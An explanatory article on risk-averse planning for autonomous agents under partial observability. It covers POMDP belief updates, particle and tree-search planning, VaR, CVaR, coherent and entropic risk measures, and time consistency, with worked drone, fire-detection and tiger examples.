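# Risk-averse decision methods for autonomous agents with partial information: robotics, healthcare and trading

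## How does an agent act when it cannot see the state?

Risk-averse planning under partial observability is a field between decision theory, robotics and artificial intelligence. It studies automated agents that must choose a series of actions without seeing everything that matters, and whose designers want to keep very bad outcomes rare or mild even if average performance suffers a little. A drone over a wildfire sees smoke but not the flames under it. A system that recommends treatment in intensive care has blood tests and monitor readings but no direct view of the infection. A trading program sees prices and has to predict what other traders are about to do. Each of these agents cannot see part of the *state*, which is everything about the world that affects what happens next. *Partial observability* means that an agent receives only incomplete or noisy signals about the state.

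The usual mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which goes back to work on control and operations research in the 1960s. In the introduction to *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) write that autonomous agents now range from aerial vehicles that coordinate firefighting to multi-agent systems that carry out financial transactions. They say that such agents have to behave safely in uncertain and partially observable surroundings, and that POMDPs with an explicit treatment of risk give a principled foundation for this. They use these applications as motivation, but their results concern a faster way to compute a risk-averse objective, so the claim still needs testing in each application.

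### The parts of the model

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state and the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the partially observable version from operations research into artificial intelligence. With costs in place of their rewards, the definition has these parts:

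- A set of states $S$. For a drone that maps a fire, a state might record which cells of a grid are burning, the wind, and the drone's own position and battery charge.
- A set of actions $A$, such as flying to a cell, hovering for a second reading or calling in a ground crew.
- A set of observations $Z$, the signals that the sensors can return. The simplest detector has two, "alarm" and "no alarm".
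- A transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- An observation model $O(z \mid a, s')$, the probability of observation $z$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Hit rates and false-alarm rates belong in this part.
- A cost $c(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- A horizon $H$, the number of steps over which costs count, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 that shrinks later costs.

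Since the agent does not know the state, it needs something else on which to base its actions. The last observation alone will not do. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that reacts only to what it currently sees, and so does the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Nor is the single most likely state enough, because a robot that is torn between the fourth and the seventh floor should perhaps go and read a sign before doing anything else. The agent instead carries a *belief* $b(s)$, its probability distribution over possible states given all it has done and observed. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each belief. The *return* is the total cost accumulated over the horizon:

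$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)$$

The same policy can produce a low return on one run and a high one on the next. A *risk-neutral* planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected return and ignores the rest of the distribution. A risk-averse planner uses the same model and changes only how it scores policies, for instance by the average over the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). Pariente and Indelman average the cost over the belief at each step, $c(b_t, a_t)$, and then add up these averages, whereas the formula above adds up the costs of the actual states. The expected return is the same either way, but the spread of outcomes can differ, which matters for risk-averse scoring.

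### Updating the belief

After each action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(z \mid b, a)}$$

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief to predict how likely each state is before the new signal arrives. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the signal likely and less to the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the signal and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

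Before any reading, a cell in a drone's fire map has a 1% chance of being on fire. The detector sounds for 90% of burning cells and, falsely, for 5% of the others. If nothing ignites or goes out between readings, the prediction step does not change the belief. Out of 10,000 cells, 100 are burning, and the detector sounds for 90 of them and for 495 of the other 9,900. One alarm therefore raises the belief in a fire to 90/585, or about 15%. Most single alarms are false despite the 90% hit rate because fires are rare. If the alarms are independent, a second raises the belief to about 77% and a third to about 98%. But if a sun-heated rock triggered the first alarm and the drone looks at the same rock from the same angle, the second alarm adds almost nothing and the belief should stay near 15%.

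When the state can change between readings, the prediction step matters too. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray work through such a case in *Beliefs*, a chapter of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). An aircraft has a 5% chance of already malfunctioning, and a healthy one has a 5% chance of developing a fault at each step. The prediction step alone raises the belief in a malfunction to nearly 10%. A warning light comes on in 70% of malfunctioning aircraft and 1% of healthy ones, so one warning raises the belief to 88%. The single fire alarm led to a much lower belief because that sensor gave false alarms more often and a fire was less likely to begin with.

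What should the drone do with a belief of 15%? That depends on the costs. Suppose that sending a crew costs 10 units whether or not there is a fire, that leaving a burning cell alone costs 100, and that one more reading costs 1, after which the agent must decide. The expected costs are then:

| Belief that the cell is burning | Leave it | Send a crew | Look once more, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
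| 1% (no reading yet) | 1.00 | 10 | 1.69 |
| 15% (one alarm) | 15.4 | 10 | 4.35 |
| 77% (two alarms) | 76.6 | 10 | 11 |

At a belief of 1%, the best choice is to leave the cell. After one alarm, sending a crew is better than doing nothing, but looking again is better than either. The second reading has an 18% chance of an alarm, after which the agent would send the crew, and an 82% chance of silence, which would bring the belief below 2% and make it reasonable to leave the cell. After two alarms, looking again is no longer useful, because the agent would send the crew whatever the third reading was. With these losses, looking again is the best choice for any belief between about 2% and 46%.

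This calculation used no rule such as "always confirm an alarm." Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. A reading is worth taking when it could change what the agent does next. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray apply the same reasoning to drone teams over wildfires in their *Introduction*, noting that drones waste time over areas whose condition is already certain.

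### Planning over beliefs

A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can discard the history. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, the cost of an action in a belief is the average $\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)$, and the update formula gives the next belief after each observation. Kaelbling and colleagues use this *belief MDP* to apply the theory of ordinary MDPs to problems with hidden states. An optimal policy for the belief MDP, combined with a correct belief update, is optimal for the original problem.

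In the best-known example of acting without seeing the state, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives −1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. With a single decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the door is safe. Over a long run, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The accuracy of listening affects the best policy as well as how often it fails. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required margin grows to five.

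Solving a belief MDP exactly is hard because even two states give infinitely many beliefs, one for every probability between 0 and 1. However, each conditional plan, or *policy tree*, has an expected cost that is linear in the belief. In the fire example, the plan "look once more, send a crew if there is an alarm, otherwise leave the cell" has an expected cost of $1.5 + 18.5b$, a straight line in the belief $b$. Leaving the cell costs $100b$, and sending the crew costs 10 at any belief. With more states, each plan gives a flat surface instead of a line. The best achievable cost at each belief lies on the lowest line or surface, so an exact solver has to find the plans that are lowest at some belief and can discard the others.

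The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With three actions and two observations there are 27 plans of two steps, 2,187 of three steps, more than 14 million of four and more than 600 trillion of five. Pruning helps a great deal in small problems, but no method can rely on it in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that fully observed problems have efficient algorithms while the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and less likely to have a fast general algorithm than the NP-complete problems of scheduling and routing. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) cites a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues that the problem is undecidable over an infinite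 horizon under several criteria, so no algorithm can settle every case. Discounting makes this less of an obstacle, because a long enough finite horizon then approximates the infinite one as closely as needed. Approximation is therefore unavoidable in practice, and it requires a more compact way to store the belief and a way to look ahead with less computation.

### Particles and search trees

A *particle* is one sampled state, a complete guess at how the world might be. A particle belief replaces the exact distribution with a few hundred or a few thousand weighted particles. To update it, a program draws each particle's next state at random from the transition model, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation in that new state. Usually the program also resamples, copying particles with large weights and dropping those with very small ones. Particles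 can describe beliefs of any shape, including a belief split between two distant places, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

A particle filter can also lose track of the true state. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray describe a caver who sits still in a dark maze while his particle filter keeps running. He learns nothing new, so his belief should not change, but random resampling removes possible locations until only one remains, and it may be wrong. The usual remedy is to inject random particles, which makes the belief somewhat less accurate. A rare danger may be missing even from the initial particles. If a program draws 100 particles for the fire cell from the 1% prior, there is a 37% chance that none has the cell burning. Without injection, and with no ignition in the transition model, no number of alarms could then raise the belief in a fire above zero. A planner that guards against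 the worst 1% of cases therefore needs particles that represent those cases.

Most current methods look ahead using *online planning*, in which the agent chooses each action while it is operating, by simulating possible futures from its current belief. It therefore doesn't have to compute a policy for beliefs it will never hold. The simulated futures form a tree with the current belief at the root. Each belief has a branch for every action, and each action has a branch for every possible observation, leading to a new belief. At a chosen depth, the program stops and estimates the remaining cost. It then works back to the root, averaging costs over observations and choosing the action with the lowest average cost at each belief. The last column of the fire table came from a tree of this kind with a single reading.

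With 10 actions and 100 distinguishable observations, a full tree three steps deep has a billion branches. *Sparse sampling* draws a few observations at random for each action, and with five samples the same tree shrinks to 125,000 branches. *Monte Carlo tree search* spends most of its simulations on actions that have looked good so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Both methods appear in *Online Belief State Planning*, another chapter of the textbook. Sampling removes the dependence on the number of observations, but the computation for sparse sampling still grows exponentially with depth. Pariente and Indelman (2026) build a sparse-sampling planner for a risk-averse objective in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, and describe it as suitable only for short horizons.

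Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, proved that, under fairly general conditions and with enough particles, a planner that does well on the particles will with high probability also do well on the real problem. Their bound does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, which is why the approach can handle continuous positions and camera images. It does depend on how far the planner looks ahead and on how well the sampled states cover the states that the observations point to. For $C$ particles and depth $D$, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor $C^D$, and more particles are needed to offset it. The theorem concerns expected return, so a risk-averse objective needs a separate proof.

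### Chance, ignorance and a wrong model

A bad outcome in a POMDP can come from chance, ignorance of the state or error in the model, and the remedies differ. Chance is the uncertainty that remains even when the agent knows the state exactly. For example, a gust may carry embers across a firebreak, and the agent cannot determine beforehand from sensor readings whether it will. The transition model represents this uncertainty, and the agent can only choose actions that reduce its exposure.

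The belief represents the agent's uncertainty about the state. The cell is either burning or not, and the 15% describes the agent's information. Further readings can reduce this uncertainty, but taking them adds to the agent's cost. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, separate it from uncertainty about future events and warn that an average over the belief can hide a dangerous state. For example, after one alarm and one silent reading, the belief in a fire is about 2% and leaving the cell has an expected cost of about 2, though the actual cost will be either 0 or 100.

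Model error is a different problem because it does not show up in the belief. Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate over hot, dry ground is 20%, but the model still has it at 5%. Two alarms then justify a belief of 17%, but the agent computes 77% and sends the crew when it should have looked again. More data may not help. In an exercise in the textbook, a self-driving car keeps updating its belief while it waits at a traffic light, and becomes extremely confident about a position that may be wrong. The textbook recommends using broader distributions where the model is in doubt and never giving an observation a probability of exactly zero. It also counts the behaviour of other agents as a separate source of uncertainty. A trading program can treat its competitors as random noise in the transition model, but if they change their behaviour in response to its trades, it will compute its risks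 from the wrong probabilities.

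## Why is the best average result not enough?

Even with a correct model and belief, a planner needs a rule for comparing policies whose costs vary from run to run. Suppose a drone can reach a lookout point by two routes. The long route goes around a ridge and always costs 10. The short route goes over the ridge and costs 5 on 98% of flights, but on the other 2% a downdraught brings the drone down and the flight costs 105. On average the short route costs 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 105 = 7, so a risk-neutral planner takes it.

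Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, point out that most people prefer a certain 50 to a 5% chance of 1,000, although the two have the same average. A planner can be made similarly cautious by ranking policies with a *risk measure*, a function that turns a distribution of costs into one number. The mean and the worst case are both risk measures. The worst case is rarely usable on its own because, as Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, a self-driving car that had to rule out every crash would stay in the garage. Most of the research therefore concerns measures between the mean and the worst case.

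### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Banks long relied on *value at risk* (VaR), the cost that an agent exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$$

At α = 0.05 the short route has a VaR of 5, because the 2% chance of a crash is less than α. The long route has a VaR of 10, so the short route is again better, and by a wider margin than on the mean. It would still be better if a crash cost a million, since VaR doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond the threshold are. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, an agent that uses VaR at α = 0.3 accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to save 0.01.

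*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The worst 5% of flights on the short route are the 2% that crash and another 3% that go normally, so the CVaR is (0.02 × 105 + 0.03 × 5)/0.05 = 45. The long route's CVaR is still 10, so it is now much the better choice.

Many texts loosely describe CVaR as the average of the costs beyond VaR, which gives the wrong answer here. The average of all costs of at least 5 is 7, and the average of all costs above 5 is 105. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) get the correct value by splitting the block of probability exactly at the threshold, so that only 3 of the 98 percentage points of normal flights count towards the tail. This matters for planners that work with particles, because a finite sample always has such blocks. In *On the coherence of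 Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) warn that a careless definition of Expected Shortfall, another name for CVaR, can remove the mathematical properties that lead people to choose it.

An earlier paper made CVaR practical to compute. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w} \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\big[(Z - w)^+\big] \right\}$$

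where $(Z-w)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $w$, or zero if it does not. One can think of $w$ as money that the operator sets aside before the flight. Any overrun then counts 1/α times, which is 20 times at α = 0.05. With nothing set aside, the short route scores 20 × 7 = 140. Setting aside 10 gives 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 95 = 48, and setting aside 5 gives 5 + 20 × 0.02 × 100 = 45, which is the minimum. The best $w$ is the VaR, so the calculation yields both numbers at once. The expression is convex in $w$, which means that a simple search cannot get stuck at a false minimum, and an average over random samples can replace the expectation. A program can also search for the best decision and the best $w$ together.

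The parameter α sets the degree of caution. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the short route the two measures behave as follows:

| α | VaR of the short route | CVaR of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 105 | 105 |

A planner that minimises CVaR takes the long route at any α below 0.4. One that minimises VaR takes the short route until α drops below 0.02, where that route's VaR jumps from 5 to 105. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in their 2002 paper that CVaR changes continuously with α, so a small error in α causes only a small error in CVaR.

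If losses follow a normal distribution and the investor demands a minimum return that restricts the choice, minimising variance, VaR or CVaR leads to the same portfolio, as Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 1999. The three measures lead to different choices when the distribution is lopsided, with many runs with small losses and a few with ruinous ones.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, looked for properties that any sensible measure of financial risk should have. They settled on four, and a measure $\rho$ that has all of them is *coherent*. For costs $Z$ and $Z'$ the four are:

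- Monotonicity: if $Z$ never costs more than $Z'$, whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost $c$ raises the risk by exactly $c$, so $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a factor $k \ge 0$ multiplies the risk by the same factor, so $\rho(kZ) = k\rho(Z)$.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two ventures together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks, so $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$.

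CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose three drones fly the short route and their crashes are independent. At α = 0.05, each drone has a VaR of 5. Any two together have a VaR of 10, because the chance that at least one of them crashes is just under 4%. Adding the third drone raises that chance to 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% threshold, so the VaR of the fleet is 115. An inspector who approved each drone separately and added up their VaRs would get 15. The CVaR of the fleet is about 117, which is less than three times the single-drone CVaR of 45, because all three are very unlikely to crash together.

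Majumdar and Pavone apply this approach to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot may cost, and they treat the risk measure as the size of the deposit. Monotonicity then means that a robot that costs less than another in every kind of weather never needs a larger deposit. Subadditivity means that two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the failure of the other. Majumdar and Pavone add two more requirements. If two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit should equal the sum of the separate ones, because neither cost offsets the other. Two tasks with the same distribution of costs should also need the same deposit. They show that every measure that meets all six requirements is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α.

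Some popular measures fail these tests badly. Roboticists often use the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, with another whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances. The first has a lower cost under one disturbance and the same cost under the rest. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum chooses the second, because its lower variance outweighs its higher mean.

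The expected cost and the worst case both meet all six requirements, so the requirements restrict how a planner may be risk-averse but don't show that it should be. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity applies to low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning its torso and another for letting its gaze wander, but it cannot perform these tasks separately, so comparing the joint risk with the separate risks has no clear meaning. Subadditivity is also disputed in finance. In *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues find that subadditive capital rules can leave a merged company more exposed to losses beyond its reserves than the two separate companies were. Their own proposal favours VaR at a suitable level.

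### Entropic risk

The oldest risk-averse criterion for Markov decision processes, which Howard and Matheson introduced in 1972, is not coherent. The *entropic risk measure* of a cost is

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = \frac{1}{\theta} \ln E\big[e^{\theta Z}\big]$$

where a larger θ > 0 means more caution. The exponential gives high costs a disproportionate weight in the average, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. For small θ the measure is approximately the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, but unlike the mean plus variance it never prefers a policy that is worse in every case. The short route scores 8.4 at θ = 0.01 and 32.5 at θ = 0.05, and the planner switches to the long route at about θ = 0.017.

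Entropic risk depends on the units of cost. If the operator records the same costs in units a tenth as large, the long route costs 100 and the short route costs 50 or 1,050. At θ = 0.01 the short route then scores about 659, so the planner switches to the long route although nothing about the flight has changed. CVaR rises in proportion to the costs, from 45 to 450. Petrik's lecture slides *Safe RL* (2023) give this dependence on scale as one reason why entropic risk is often impractical. Another is that θ has no simple interpretation, whereas α is a fraction of outcomes.

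CVaR, however, ignores every outcome outside the tail. At α = 0.02, the short route scores 105 whether a normal flight costs 5 or 50. A designer can fix this by using a weighted average of CVaR and the mean, which is still coherent. Entropic risk already takes every outcome into account. It is also easier to compute, because applying it to the risk at the next step gives the risk of the whole return. A planner can therefore work backwards one step at a time, as it does with averages. CVaR of the whole return lacks this property.

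Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that the two measures belong to one family. In the formula with the amount $w$ set aside, CVaR applies a penalty of 1/α per unit of overrun. The same formula gives entropic risk if the penalty instead grows exponentially and underspending earns some credit.

### One run and many runs

Over 1,000 flights, the short route leads to about 20 crashes and a total cost of about 7,000, compared with 10,000 for the long route. The short route would cost more only if there were more than 50 crashes, which almost never happens. An operator with a large fleet and a budget for repairs therefore has good reason to choose the route with the lower average cost.

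An operator with one drone and no replacement is in a different position. The chance of completing 50 flights over the ridge without a crash is 36%, and after a crash there are no further flights to offset the loss. For this reason, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) argue in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that minimising expected cost is reasonable only when what matters is performance over many runs, and that it suits missions poorly when one large deviation can end them. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that her self-driving car does not crash on average. Petrik gives the example of pest control on a farm, where each run lasts a year and a failed crop can be catastrophic. His three policies all earn an average of $1,000 a season, but some have much more variable results than others.

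The argument against relying on the average assumes that the agent gets few runs and cannot recover from a bad one. Neither condition holds for a cheap sensor that fails in one mission out of fifty if the operator has spares. The case for caution is therefore much stronger when treating a patient in intensive care than when running a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a parcel.

### Pricing the crash instead

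Supporters of expected utility theory think that none of this calls for a new kind of objective. *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) describes the theory as the model of rational choice in most of economics and statistics, though less so in finance. The theory requires the decision maker to give each outcome a number that reflects how good or bad it is, and then to choose the option with the best average. The number for losing the only drone should account for the flights that can no longer take place, the fires that nobody will spot and the danger to people on the ground. If losing 1,000 is more than ten times as bad as losing 100, the numbers should reflect that too.

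In the example, the short route has a higher average cost than the long one only if 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × $C$ is greater than 10, where $C$ is the cost of a flight that ends in a crash. This requires $C$ to be above 255. An operator who prefers a certain cost of 10 is therefore treating a crash as worse than 255, and should have entered a figure that high instead of 105. If 105 is correct, a planner that takes the long route adds an average of 3 units of cost per flight. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system in use on aircraft, follows the expected-cost approach.

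Defenders of the theory can also answer the argument from single runs. Without relying on long-run averages, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising an expected utility, even when choosing only once. The most disputed axiom, *independence*, requires that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C to the same gamble with B in place of A. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, presents an influential argument for the axioms, that agents who violate them will make plainly bad choices in some problems with several stages.

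CVaR violates independence, as the two routes show. Suppose the drone must file its route the evening before, and there is a 90% chance that the flight will be cancelled, at zero cost. For the long route, the worst 5% of outcomes all cost 10. For the short route, they consist of a 0.2% chance of a crash and a 4.8% chance of a normal flight, with an average cost of 9. The planner therefore files the short route. But if it learns in the morning that the flight is on, the CVaR of the short route is 45 again, and it wants to switch to the long one. Judged by CVaR the evening before, the planner does better if it commits to a route without hearing the news, and it would accept up to 1 unit of extra cost to avoid hearing it. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any violation of independence leads to some situations in which the agent avoids information.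 This is an awkward defect in an agent whose main difficulty is that it does not know enough about the state. Entropic risk avoids the problem because ranking policies by it is equivalent to maximising the expectation of an exponential utility.

Every choice that a CVaR planner makes is one that some expected-utility planner would also make. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which the policy with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest expected overrun above the threshold $w$, once $w$ has its best value. The difference is that the CVaR planner adjusts $w$ to the available options, while expected utility theory requires the agent to fix its utilities in advance.

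### Is a tail level easier to choose than a price?

The most common reply to the objection is that nobody knows the right cost to assign to a bad outcome. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until a robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour. Petrik describes expected utility as powerful but hard to interpret and optimise. The drone's designer might set the cost of a crash at 300 and be satisfied when the drone goes around the ridge. On a calmer day, when the chance of a crash is 1%, the drone flies over the ridge, because the detour is now worthwhile only if a crash costs more than 505. If the designer then raises the cost to a million, the drone will take the detour to avoid a crash risk of one in 200,000. Each of these choices is right if the cost is right, but that doesn't help a designer who has no independent way to find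 the cost and judges each figure by the behaviour it produces.

A limit on CVaR is also easier to state and to check. For example, an inspector can check the rule "the worst 5% of flights may cost no more than 50 on average" against records of 1,000 flights by averaging the 50 with the highest costs. Even this many flights give only a rough answer, because chance alone will often move the number of crashes between 16 and 24, and the estimate between 37 and 53. A smaller α would need more flights. Regulators have nevertheless found such rules workable. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR. CVaR also offers some protection against a wrong model, because it equals the worst expected cost under a limited amount of model error, as Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust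 Decision-Making*.

It is less clear that α is easier to choose well. Pariente and Indelman present it as a way for practitioners to move between risk-neutral and increasingly conservative planning. Finance conventionally uses the round numbers 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. But the choice of α affects how heavily the planner weighs a crash, even if no one works out by how much. When the chance of a crash is below α, as in the example, minimising CVaR gives the same result as minimising the mean with the crash 1/α times as likely. At α = 0.05, the planner treats the 2% chance as 40% and takes the long route whenever the loss assigned to a crash exceeds 17.5. An operator who would find that too cautious has chosen the wrong α, and can discover this only by considering how bad a crash would be.

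Setting α does not remove the need to assign a cost to rare disasters either. Suppose the short route leads to a crash once in 1,000 flights and a crash still costs 105. At α = 0.05, the route's CVaR is then 7, and the cautious planner takes the short route over the ridge. It would take the long route only if a crash cost more than 255, the same threshold the risk-neutral planner had when crashes were 20 times as common. For accidents with a probability of one in a million, a factor of 20 makes little difference, and the decision depends almost entirely on the cost the designer has entered. Only a much smaller α would give such accidents more weight.

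Majumdar and Pavone leave open which particular measure to use. They suggest learning it from how people judge risks in each application, and they have taken first steps toward this with colleagues. This would make a robot about as cautious as the people it learned from, which is useful only if those people judge rare disasters well.

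## What changes when risk aversion meets a hidden state?

The choice between the long and the short route was a single decision, but on most missions an agent decides many times and learns something between decisions. A risk-neutral planner can choose each action from its current belief alone. A planner that minimises the CVaR of the whole mission also needs the cost accumulated so far, which it may be unable to determine when the state is hidden.

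### Why the belief is not enough

Suppose the drone flies a first leg before it reaches the ridge. This leg costs nothing on 90% of missions, but on the other 10% a headwind makes it cost 20. The headwind has no connection with the downdraught over the ridge. The drone then takes either the long route, which costs 10, or the short one, which costs 5 except for a 2% chance of a crash and a cost of 105. It has four possible policies. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs over the whole mission are:

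| Route after a free first leg | Route after a costly first leg | CVaR of the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 30 |
| Long | Short | 29 |
| Short | Long | 57 |
| Short | Short | 57.8 |

The best policy takes the short route only after a headwind. With or without a headwind, the drone reaches the ridge in the same place and with the same belief about the downdraught, so a rule based only on that belief cannot produce this policy. Under the best policy, the worst 5% of missions are the worst half of the 10% that have a headwind. For the worst half (α = 0.5), the short route has a CVaR of 9, slightly better than the long route's 10.

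Expected cost never causes this complication. Let $K$ be the cost that the agent has already incurred, $F$ the cost still to come and $h$ the agent's history. Then

$$E[K + F \mid h] = E[K \mid h] + E[F \mid h]$$

The first term is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot affect the choice. The second depends on the history only through the belief. A CVaR planner instead minimises the expected overrun above a threshold $w$, which is

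$$E\big[(K + F - w)^+ \mid h\big]$$

This expression cannot be split into past and future parts, because the harm from a further unit of cost depends on how much of the allowance $w$ is left. In the example, the best $w$ is 25. A drone that has used 20 has 5 left, and its expected overrun is 5 on the long route and 2 on the short one. A drone that has used nothing has an expected overrun of 0 on the long route and 1.6 on the short one.

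A summary of the past is a *sufficient statistic* if the agent can choose optimally from it alone. In *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019) explain that the belief is sufficient in ordinary POMDPs because expectation is linear. They point out that an agent with a nonlinear utility needs to know its accumulated cost even when it can see the true state. A common workaround is to assume that the agent can observe this cost.

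That assumption fails when the cost depends on the hidden state. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a defect did 20 units of damage on the last leg, which mechanics will find only after landing, and a 10% chance that a defect will do the same on the next leg. If both chances refer to the same defect, the total damage is 40 with a probability of 10%, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 40. If the two defects are independent, the total is 40 with a probability of 1% and 20 with a probability of 18%, and the CVaR is 22. The belief about the next leg and the distribution of past damage are the same in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only if it knows the joint distribution of the hidden state and the past cost.

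Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the joint distribution of hidden state and accumulated cost is enough. Let $\mu(s, k)$ be the probability that the state is $s$ and the cost so far is $k$. Without discounting, and in the notation used here, the update after action $a$ and observation $z$ is

$$\mu'(s', k') = \frac{O(z \mid a, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, \mu\big(s,\, k' - c(s,a)\big)}{P(z \mid \mu, a)}$$

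This is the ordinary belief update, except that it also tracks the accumulated cost under each hypothesis about the state. The problem becomes a fully observed MDP in which individual steps have zero cost and the whole accumulated cost is counted at the end. If the cost does not depend on the hidden state, the accumulated cost is the same under every hypothesis, and the agent needs only its belief and one running total.

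Bäuerle and Rieder minimise the expected value of an increasing function of the total cost. CVaR fits this form once the planner has fixed $w$, because the overrun never falls as the total cost rises. An outer search can then find the best $w$. Their theorem requires a strictly increasing function, but the overrun is zero whenever the total cost is below $w$. Giving the mean a small weight in the objective, as some designers do anyway, makes the function strictly increasing.

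A particle filter can store the joint distribution simply by keeping a running total of cost for each particle. Planning is harder, because two situations with the same belief may now need different actions, so the planner must distinguish many more situations. Entropic risk needs only a distribution over hidden states, although this is not the ordinary belief. The update multiplies the weight of each old state by $e^{\theta c(s,a)}$, so states that would have meant high past costs get more weight than the evidence alone would justify. Laschos and colleagues extend this to utilities that are sums of exponentials, using one such distribution for each exponential. For a few exponentials, this takes far less memory than a grid over states and costs.

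### One risk level for the mission, or one for every step

In the headwind example, the best plan at take-off is to fly the short route if the drone meets the headwind on the first leg. But suppose the drone meets the headwind, reaches the ridge and recomputes the CVaR of the remaining flight at α = 0.05. The CVaR is now 45 for the short route and 10 for the long one, so the drone switches to the long route. With replanning, it always takes the long route, which raises the CVaR of the whole mission, as computed at take-off, from 29 to 30.

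An objective is *time-consistent* if a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal as the agent carries it out. Expected cost is time-consistent, but CVaR is not when used as a *static risk measure*, which scores the whole return once. An online planner recomputes its plan at every step. If it minimizes static CVaR each time, its actions are not guaranteed to add up to a policy with a low CVaR, though the loss in the example is small.

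One remedy is to apply CVaR again at each step. *Iterated CVaR* (ICVaR) works backwards from the end of the mission, like an ordinary planner, but takes the CVaR over the next belief where the ordinary planner takes the average. For a policy $\pi$ with value $V^\pi$, Pariente and Indelman define the value of an action in a belief as

$$Q^\pi(b, a) = c(b, a) + \gamma\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi(b') \mid b, a\big]$$

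where $b'$ is the next belief. The value of each belief already contains all the caution that the planner will apply from there on, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later. The belief is also sufficient again. Pariente and Indelman give a practical reason for this choice as well: the recursive equations for static CVaR are hard to solve.

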